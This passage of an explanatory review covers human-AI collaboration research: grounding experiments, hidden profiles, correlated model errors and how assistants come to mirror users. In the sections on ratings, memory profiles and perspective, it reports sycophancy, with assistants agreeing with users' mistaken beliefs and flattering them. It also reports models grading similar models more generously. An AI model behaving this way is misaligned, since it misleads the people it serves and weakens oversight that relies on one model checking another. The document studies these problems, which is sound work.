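People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied heavily on geometry. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person again, it kept no more of its earlier wording if that description had worked than if it had failed. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed it to use short, analogy-based descriptions. Accuracy improved slightly, and the descriptions became as short as those between people. The mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people, so length was not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar habits of interpretation.

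Zeng and colleagues allowed more conversation. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets to a matcher, who could ask any number of questions before placing each one. Across 89 pairs, only pairs of two people became more accurate, by about 4 percentage points per round. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person was the matcher, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. With the roles reversed, accuracy did not change significantly.

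Pairs of AIs did differently in the two experiments: they became nearly perfect with the tangrams but lost about 5 points per round with the baskets. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would respond quickly, while Jones and colleagues let GPT-5 reason somewhat and gave feedback after every turn. Either difference could be responsible. Both teams found that human-AI pairs did much worse than human pairs.

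### Does better grounding improve the result?

Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. In each pair, a Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker had to build it from a set of 24. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress. These pairs solved significantly more puzzles, so sharing a view of the task improved the joint result.

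Conversation helped less. Neither group of pairs became more accurate over four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept coming up. In earlier studies, people who could not see each other's work talked more to compensate, but these pairs made fewer clarifications and repairs without the snapshots than with them. When one Worker asked whether she had placed a piece correctly, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see her progress and moved on to the next piece. People did adapt to the AI, for instance by adopting its identification numbers for the pieces. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and Poelitz and colleagues expect other models to behave differently.

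Newer assistants often ask clarifying questions before they answer, which should help them give users what they want. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can also make people less careful. Their 180 participants considered an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers planted a mistake in two of the three recommendations each person saw, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

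| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations, so people may have accepted more of them partly because they better fit what they wanted. But people who were asked questions were also less likely to point out a mistake in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about (23%) than in a part it had not (37%). Zheng and colleagues argue that feeling understood may reduce the effort people put into checking. Checking still matters because an assistant that knows what sort of lock someone wants can get the delivery date wrong.

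Better grounding could plausibly improve results, and the earlier finding that people who are good at perspective-taking do better with an AI is consistent with this. However, there is still little evidence that conversation itself improves joint performance. A benchmark like RIFTS measures whether a model asks a question but not whether the question helps anyone.

### Ten agents guessing a number

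Partners can also be too alike to coordinate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave a number-guessing game to groups of ten AI agents, with no human players. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see each other's guesses, did not know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

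Suppose the target is 63 and ten agents each propose 6. The total is 60, which is too low. If they all move up to 7, the total is 70, which is too high, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. They can reach 63 if three agents move up to 7 while the other seven stay at 6. To do this, they need to pursue the same goal but respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1, 200 with each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules, the second gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. The Decoder's *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work* quotes two agents from a group with the third set. One stuck with 6 because it predicted that others would guess higher and lower, and the other chose 8 to balance any guesses of 9 or 10.

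To measure coordination, Riedl used two agents' current guesses as the signals and their next guesses as the target. He split the information into parts using Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, then took the median over all pairs in a group. Neither redundancy nor synergy alone predicted whether a group would find the number, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The effect is on the log-odds of success, so each amplified the benefit of the other by about 27% (e^0.24 ≈ 1.27).

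Riedl and Rosas interpret the redundancy as alignment on a common goal and the synergy as complementary roles. This interpretation fits the game well, but the measure does not establish it. The target was what the agents did next, not the hidden number, so agents that kept moving up and down together could also show redundancy. Riedl randomly assigned the instructions, but not the levels of redundancy and synergy. The third set of instructions made the agents' behavior more coordinated, but success rates did not differ significantly among the three sets. An analysis of whether those instructions improved success by increasing synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

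Riedl acknowledges that the results come from a single task. In that task, identical behavior is almost certain to fail, whereas a doctor and her AI can give the same answer and both be right. The experiment is better evidence that shared goals and different contributions can work together than that any particular mix of the two would help a human-AI pair.

### Facts that only one member knows

A shared goal does not ensure that partners pool what they know. Suppose three doctors are choosing between two drugs. All of them know the same two facts in favor of drug A, and each knows a different fact in favor of drug B. If the facts are equally important, B is the better choice by three to two. But each doctor knows two facts in favor of A and only one in favor of B, so all three arrive at the meeting favoring A.

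Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group's combined information favors one option but most members initially prefer another. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) began this line of research with groups that simulated a political caucus. The groups tended to choose the candidate most members had initially preferred. Later research found that discussion tends to reinforce what members already have in common, according to *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022).

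This is partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more of the doctors know it. If each of the three doctors has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, and a fact that all three know has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). The doctors may also take their unanimity as confirmation, although they all relied on the same two facts.

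An AI could help a team by tracking who knows what. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* proposes an assistant that identifies information only one member has and encourages that member to share it. The proposal is based on data from 145 people in 29 all-human teams, who pooled clues to work out the target, culprit and time of an art heist. The data show where such an assistant might be useful, but not how a team would respond to one.

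*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses hidden profiles to test how well a person leads a team of AI agents. The leader has to gather information from the agents, make sure there is time to discuss every relevant option, and combine what she learns into a decision. The doctor is in a similar position when her assistant has access to old records. If she asks only about the film, they may talk fluently about evidence they both have and never discuss the records.

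The problem remains when language models replace all the people. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests groups of language models on hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the shared facts suggest a convincing but wrong answer, and the hidden facts overturn it only when combined. As the title indicates, the groups often failed.

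### How much agreement is worth

Once a doctor and an AI have each reached an answer, comparing their answers can reveal mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68).

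Now suppose the AI copies the doctor's answer in a random half of cases and judges independently in the rest. Both are right in 72% of cases (the average of 80% and 64%) and both are wrong in 12% (the average of 20% and 4%), so when they agree, they are right 72/84 = 86% of the time. If the AI always copies her, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, no better than her own answer.

| AI's behavior | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree | Doctor's errors exposed, out of 200 in 1,000 cases |
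|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 68% | 94% | 160 |
| Copies half the time | 84% | 86% | 80 |
| Always copies | 100% | 80% | 0 |

The AI's answers are 80% accurate in every row, so a hospital could not see the difference from the AI's accuracy alone. If it judged the partnership by how often the doctor and the AI agreed, it would prefer the AI that exposes none of her errors. The doctor can use disagreements to find cases to look at again, but not to determine who is right, since in this example each is right half the time when they disagree.

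Copying is only one reason why two partners might make the same mistakes. If both are right 80% of the time and q is the share of cases in which both are wrong, then

accuracy when they agree = (0.6 + q) / (0.6 + 2q).

Copying half the time makes q equal to 0.12, but q could also reach 0.12 without any copying if a batch of X-rays misled the doctor and the AI separately. Their agreement would be equally weak evidence in both cases.

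Agreement would be even more reliable than with independent errors if the two were never wrong about the same patient. In the formula, q would then be 0, and they would be right whenever they agreed. They would disagree in 40% of cases, so the doctor would spend more time on second looks, but those cases would include all of her errors.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. With four options, two partners who are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they choose the same wrong answer in only 1.3% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. This advantage shrinks if both are drawn to the same wrong answer.

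### Whose mistakes differ?

*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that included both physicians and models outperformed single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

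The researchers combined the answers statistically, so no physician had to decide whether to believe a model. The result shows what a hospital could gain from separate opinions, but little about what happens when a doctor reads the AI's opinion before forming her own. If she adopts its mistakes, q goes up just as it does when the AI copies her. Written cases also give everyone the same facts. In a clinic, the doctor might notice something nobody wrote down, which would give her another way to catch the AI's errors.

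A second AI is a less dependable check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

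This weakens a common safeguard, having a model from one company check the work of a model from another. Vaccaro and colleagues did this in their automated meta-analysis, and the second model agreed with most of the first one's decisions. That agreement is still reassuring, but less so than agreement between two judges known to make unrelated mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied how similarity between models affects their use in supervising each other. Two very accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues built a measure of similarity that corrects for this and focuses on whether the models' mistakes coincide. When one model graded the answers of others, it gave higher scores to models similar to it. In a separate test, they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones,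 and the strong models gained more when the two had complementary knowledge.

In the tangram game, two copies of GPT-5 understood each other almost perfectly by the end, probably because they interpreted the figures in the same way. But similar habits of interpretation may also lead two models to misread the same X-ray, so a partner who is easy to understand can be a poor choice for catching mistakes. This problem may grow as models improve, because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A hospital that upgrades both its diagnostic AI and the AI that checks it could end up with fewer errors overall but catch a smaller share of them.

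## Why assistants come to mirror their users

An assistant can come to copy a doctor's answers, and so hide her errors, without its developers intending it. Developers train assistants on ratings that can reward agreement, and a stored profile or the doctor's wording can reveal which answer she expects. Models may also learn from people whose views earlier models helped to form.

### Ratings that reward agreement

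A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting which ones people would choose. Developers adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, agreement raises the score.

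Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024) provided the original evidence that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. They found this in comparisons that Anthropic had collected, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Optimizing an assistant against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this preference remained after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

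A rater can prefer agreement without sharing the user's belief, because an agreeable answer may seem kinder or save the user embarrassment. Raters may also favor answers that match their own beliefs, which also rewards agreement with the user when they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues expect this bias to be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that giving the two jobs to different people would produce less sycophantic models.

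Balancing the opinions in the training data would not stop assistants from mirroring their users. Raters can reward agreement whether a user supports or opposes a policy, so the reward model can learn to score agreement highly whatever the user thinks.

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI attributes such lapses to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

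### How a slight preference grows

Shapira and colleagues also explain how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

P(rater chooses answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. In an idealized version of training, the developers then reweight the model's answers according to their scores:

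new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard they optimize.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it in 30% of its answers before this stage of training. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, and if they prefer corrections 60% of the time, it divides the odds by the same amount.

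| Optimization strength (β) | Agreement if raters prefer agreement | Agreement if raters prefer corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

The increase also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed in only 1% of its answers, the same preference for agreement would raise this to 7% at β = 5, rather than 76%. Mirroring should therefore be more common on questions where the model's answers already vary.

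Whether training makes a model agree more or less depends on how strongly raters favor particular responses, as well as on how often they prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement to nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, an exceptionally clear correction, to agreement 99% of the time. The tenth correction raises the average score of the corrections above that of agreement, so training makes the model agree less.

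Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several answers to each prompt and returning the one with the highest score. If 30% of answers agree with the user and these always score higher than the others, the user will receive an agreeing answer 76% of the time with four candidates and 94% of the time with eight.

To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken user beliefs, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased agreement with the user's mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the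 others.

The reward models scored truthful answers higher more often than not, but a model fully trained against a reward model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than the version before that stage. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct when generating the answers for scoring, so those answers may differ from what an assistant would write unprompted. The reward models that companies use privately may also behave differently.

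It is hard to tell whether developers have since reduced the problem. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini between October 2025 and January 2026, using 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or agreement. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic), the average score without special instructions rose from 1.90 for generation 2.0 to 2.64 for generation 2.5. Scores fell with generation 3.0, but its best model only matched Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.42 against 1.43, averaged over all the instructions tested). This evidence is weak because a single independent researcher ran the study, one of the tested models did the scoring, and the five people who checked its scores were Keough and people he knew, including three relatives. Still, it suggests that newer models are not necessarily less sycophantic.

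### What a stored profile changes

Most tests of sycophancy use a single prompt, but assistants increasingly draw on earlier conversations. Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then gave ten stories of personal conflict to five models from 2025. Each story ended in a question such as "Was I wrong?" and came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

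Each model responded under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student extracted from those conversations). A response counted as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its judgments matched the majority verdict of three people in 81.5% of a sample. The changes in the table are estimates in percentage points.

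| Model | Agreement without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on agreement than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Two other results fit that explanation. Models that described a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more agreeable, although the researchers could check this for only two models. Padding the prompt with unrelated, machine-written conversations also increased agreement,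 by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini.

The result for unrelated conversations means that not all of the increase comes from personalization. A model that becomes more agreeable because its prompt is longer is not responding to stored information about the user. Either way, the user receives support that she would not have received in a fresh session. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with some of the long contexts and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversation histories.

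*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests stored beliefs more aggressively. Each of its 200 sycophancy cases combines a list of memories about a user with a question that calls for an objective answer. The median failure rate across 18 models was about 98%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% of the cases and Gemini 3 Pro failed all of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that led models to fail, so these figures do not measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. They also counted a case as failed if any of three responses was sycophantic. Under that rule, a model that responded sycophantically one time in four would fail 58% of cases. The test is better evidence that stored beliefs contribute to the problem, because turning the memories off reduced failures substantially.

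Blocking more of the memories also reduced failures, but it kept the assistants from using helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories whose wording closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the assistants failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Because the same stored fact can improve one answer and bias another, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents ignore, constrain, update or use a retrieved memory as each case requires.

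### Taking the user's perspective

An assistant can adopt a user's perspective without saying the user is right, and context affects this form of mirroring differently. Jain and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, explain possible government policies on ten topics such as immigration and taxes. Each student read explanations written with and without their own conversation history and rated from 1 to 4 how closely the explanations reflected their political views.

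Access to the history made no significant difference on its own. The effect depended on whether the model could infer the student's politics from it. When the inference was very accurate, the rating was about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model could infer nothing. So perspective mirroring seems to require information about the user, while agreement can increase without it. The students' queries often revealed little about their politics, so a longer history, or one with more political questions, might have a larger effect.

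In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, with two invented users. They gave the users opposing opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs, typical of Republican and Democratic voters, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions not directly related to those topics. Answers for the Republican-leaning user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic-leaning user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. This happened both when the opinions were in the user's custom instructions and when ChatGPT had stored them in its memory during conversation.

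The study is small and mostly qualitative, with one invented user on each side. But it included a third account with no stated opinions, and ChatGPT's answers to that account most resembled its answers to the Democratic-leaning user with custom instructions. Without that comparison, an observer might have mistaken the answers to the Democratic-leaning user for mirroring, when they were close to ChatGPT's default. The doctor can guard against the same mistake by submitting the same X-ray with a different stated opinion.

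Repeating the opinions ten times did not get them into ChatGPT's memory, but discussing them and giving reasons did. If that is typical, opinions a user has argued for are the most likely to shape later answers.

### Narrow questions and narrow answers

A user's wording can reveal her opinion even when the assistant has no stored profile of her. Shapira and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change, which implies a belief without stating it. Studies reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that models agreed more often when users gave their opinion in the first message than when they objected to an answer afterwards. The studies also found more agreement with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third person. The dental chatbots that deferred to an unnamed radiologist might therefore have deferred even more to a user who presented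 the diagnosis as her own.

A question can limit the answer even when the system has no tendency to agree, as with the coffee drinker who searched only for health risks. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues studied this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) by comparing conversational search using a language model with conventional web search. Jain and colleagues report that people searched more selectively when they used the language model for political explanations.

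An experiment from March and April 2026 found similar narrowing on a nonpolitical subject. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalog of about 4,000. One group used menus and a search box, another used an AI chatbot, and a third had both. Some participants could win a ticket to the event they chose, so they had a reason to search carefully. To measure how much people valued their choices, the researchers had them choose between the ticket and various amounts of cash up to $50.

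| Average per participant | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalog | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

The chatbot had no profiles of its users and did not try to infer their tastes. It returned the events that best matched each message. Users narrowed the results themselves, because they could ask only for what they thought might be there. One person asked for "food related events", although a menu would have shown that the catalog contained only music, sports, and arts and theater. Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber because people's guesses about the catalog determined which parts of it they saw. The term usually describes a stronger effect, in which people become more certain or more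 extreme, but the experiment did not measure that.

People who had a particular event in mind did about as well with chat as with menus, but those who were just exploring valued their choices $15.89 less with chat than with menus and $21.14 less than with both together. Allu and Kagan assigned the interfaces at random, so they can say that chat caused people to search fewer categories. They are more careful about claiming that this narrower search led to worse choices, since people who searched more widely may have found better events simply because they put in more effort.

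The results were much the same whether the chatbot used GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. But all three versions used the same search system, and the models only wrote the accompanying replies. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a stronger model could broaden a search if it helped decide what to look for.

### When bias passes in both directions

People also learn from assistants, and developers train new models on what people write and prefer. Suppose radiologists label 55% of borderline films as pneumonia when only 50% should get that label. An AI trained to match their labels as often as possible, but unable to tell borderline films apart, will label them all pneumonia. Radiologists who see its answers may then label more borderline films as pneumonia, and the next AI will learn from those labels.

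Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in experiments that interaction between people and AI can amplify bias. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite these experiments in support of their argument in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, but they consider the evidence incomplete because much of it comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, and most research examines how AI influences people but not how people influence AI in turn. They hypothesize that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

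They support it with a mathematical model in which one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same number. In every round, each person makes a new, noisy observation and combines all her observations so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then updates its estimate by combining everyone's. Each person commits correlation neglect in every round, because she treats the AI's estimate as independent although it already includes her earlier observations.

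Let a be the AI's trust in each person and b each person's trust in the AI. Full trust is 1, and at 0.1 a partner's estimate counts for only a tenth of its stated precision. The group almost surely never reaches the truth if

(N − 1)ab > 1.

The left side is the factor that multiplies an observation's extra weight on each trip from the people to the AI and back. At 0.9, each trip adds less than the one before, and an observation never counts for more than about ten times what it should. People become overconfident, but their estimates still approach the truth because nearly all observations are overcounted equally. At 1.1, each trip adds more than the last, and after 50 trips the earliest observations count more than a thousand times as heavily as the newest ones, so their errors become permanent.

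With 100 people, values of a and b just above 0.1 exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a fairly weak condition, but it is weak only if the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. If the AI averages people's reports, a is 1/(N − 1), and the left side reduces to b. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, regardless of the group's size. The model also leaves out fact-checking and whatever the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both could pull the group back toward the truth.

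### Simulated agents and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held an opinion on a contested question taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all the opinions and issued a summary, and the agents then revised their opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one question, the agents began in two opposing camps and held almost identical views after 200 rounds.

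The simulation shows that language models can behave this way when researchers assign them a level of trust in the authority, but it is not evidence that people would. The agents received no new facts from outside and were all copies of one model, so they may have converged more readily than a varied group of people. The researchers also simulated the slower process of training a new model on human data by putting the agents' latest opinions in the authority's prompt, without retraining any model.

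Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave the public access to versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers put more weight on what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. If each version had learned from people whom the last one influenced, variety should start to fall faster after a switch. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. For these users, the estimated effect of an update was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

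These results are consistent with a loop but do not establish one. Qiu and colleagues did not observe what data the new versions were trained on, and a new version may change what people type because it is better at different tasks. Variety in people's messages is also a rough guide to variety in their beliefs, since someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for work may hold the same opinions as before. The researchers call their evidence early-stage and suggest randomized experiments. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

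If the hypothesis is right, personalization would not remove the problem. A social media feed selects different material for each person, whereas developers mostly train a language model on the combined preferences of all its users, which could draw everyone toward the same views. Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring the model to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their equations, the loop needs only one person and one AI, provided that the product of their trust in each other is greater than 1.

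## How mirrored evidence raises confidence without adding information

A person and an AI can form a misleading loop even if the AI learns nothing from her between conversations. This happens if the AI chooses examples to fit what she has just said and she treats them as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths analyzed this case mathematically and then tested it on people.

### One restaurant, two opinions

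Suppose many people have heard about a new restaurant. They know it is either good, in which case 80% of customers' reviews are favorable, or poor, in which case 20% are. Everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Each person tells an assistant whether she thinks the restaurant is good or poor and asks to see a review. People give each answer with the probability they assign to it, so 60% say "good" and 40% say "poor".

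An impartial assistant would show each of them a real review picked at random. A mirroring assistant produces the kind of review she would expect to see if she were right. Someone who said "good" gets a favorable review 80% of the time, and someone who said "poor" gets one 20% of the time. She takes it for a random real review and updates by Bayes' rule. If it is favorable, her belief that the restaurant is good becomes

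(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86,

and if it is unfavorable, the same calculation gives 0.27.

People who said "good" therefore end up with an average belief in "good" of 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.74. Those who said "poor" average 0.39, so their belief in "poor" has risen from 0.40 to 0.61. Each group has become surer of what it said. But 60% of people average 0.74 and 40% average 0.39, so the average over everyone is still 0.60.

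| Average belief that the restaurant is good | Real review | Mirrored review |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant is good, user said "good" | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Restaurant is good, user said "poor" | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Restaurant is poor, user said "good" | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Restaurant is poor, user said "poor" | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With real reviews, beliefs follow the restaurant. With mirrored reviews, they follow what the user said.

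The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. Let p(h) be the users' starting belief in hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the probability of example d if h is true. Across all users, the mirroring assistant produces example d with frequency Σ p(h) p(d|h), which is exactly how often they expected to see it. Call this p(d). The average belief in h afterwards is

Σ p(d) p(h|d) = p(h),

so it hasn't moved. Among users who stated h, the average is

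p(h) × Σ p(d|h)² / p(d).

The sum is never less than 1, because the examples that most strongly support h are also the ones the assistant is most likely to send to someone who stated h. For "good", the sum is 1.23, and 0.6 × 1.23 = 0.74.

Economists call the first result the martingale property. When someone fully trusts a source, and is right to, their belief after hearing from it is on average the same as before. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) defines several kinds of biased updating as departures from this property. Users of the mirroring assistant satisfy the property as a group, so a survey of their average opinion would show no change even as the two camps moved apart.

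The average stays the same when people state each view with a probability that matches their confidence in it. If everyone instead stated the view they thought more likely, they would all say "good" and the average would rise to 0.74. In both cases, people become more confident in the view they stated.

Repetition makes the effect extreme. Someone who says "good" ten times will typically see eight favorable reviews and two unfavorable ones, which puts her odds that the restaurant is good at about 6,000 to 1. Someone who says "poor" ten times typically ends up with odds of about 2,700 to 1 that it is poor. If people instead choose what to say each time according to their current belief, 60% of them eventually become almost certain that the restaurant is good and 40% that it is poor, regardless of which is true. They would not notice the problem from the reviews alone, because each sequence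 appears exactly as often as they would expect from real reviews.

### Why this is worse than double counting

The mirrored review depends only on what the user said and on chance, so it adds 0 bits of information about the restaurant. The user's uncertainty still falls, on average from 0.97 bits to 0.70. With a real review, this 0.27-bit fall would have been a gain in information.

Correlation neglect also makes people too sure, but the evidence they count twice came from the world. To compare the two mistakes, suppose that 60% of restaurants like this one are good and that users know nothing else about it, so what they say is unrelated to whether it is good. We can score each belief by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the restaurant is good and 0 if it is poor.

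| What the user receives | Average error | Error she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| A real review | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| A real review, counted twice | 0.177 | 0.056 |
| A mirrored review | 0.324 | 0.156 |

The person who counts a real review twice is badly overconfident but still better off than if she had seen no review. (In the cue model, double counting could do net harm because it also distorted how the doctor weighed her other evidence.) The mirrored review makes the user worse off by exactly as much as she thinks it helped her.

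Someone who reads a hundred real reviews and counts each of them twice will still almost certainly know what the restaurant is like, while a hundred mirrored reviews only make her more confident in what she already said. If she learns that she has been double-counting, she can also discount the repeated part and keep the rest, but a wholly mirrored review contains nothing else to keep.

The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues combines features of both mistakes. The AI creates the overlap, as a mirroring assistant does, but the information that circulates began as real observations, so people can still reach the truth if trust is low enough. If a user's only source is an assistant that only mirrors her, no level of trust will lead her to the truth.

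### Guessing a rule from examples

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them find it by proposing other triples, to which he answered yes or no. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people guessed a narrower rule and tested only triples that fitted it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Failing to Falsify* that only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement. For each triple that fitted their current guess, those six had tried 1.79 that broke it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

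In the new version, the hidden rule was "even numbers", and an assistant running on GPT-5.1 gave participants examples after they guessed the rule. Someone who guesses "numbers rising by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both her rule and the real one. She would learn a lot from 14, 2, 30, which fits only the real rule. Each of the 557 participants took part in one of five conditions, including the default chatbot, a chatbot told to give examples that confirmed the person's rule, another told to give disconfirming examples, and random sequences of even numbers.

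With random sequences, 29.5% of people discovered the rule, against 5.9% with the default chatbot. The researchers also asked people how likely their hypothesis was to be right and compared the ratings in the first and third rounds.

| Examples | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Confirming | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | +5.4 |
| Disconfirming | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 |

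Most people's guesses were wrong, so they should have lost confidence. With the default chatbot they became slightly more confident, and the increase was not significantly different from the increase with deliberately confirming examples. Even among people who never discovered the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples, while it fell by 15.8 points with disconfirming ones.

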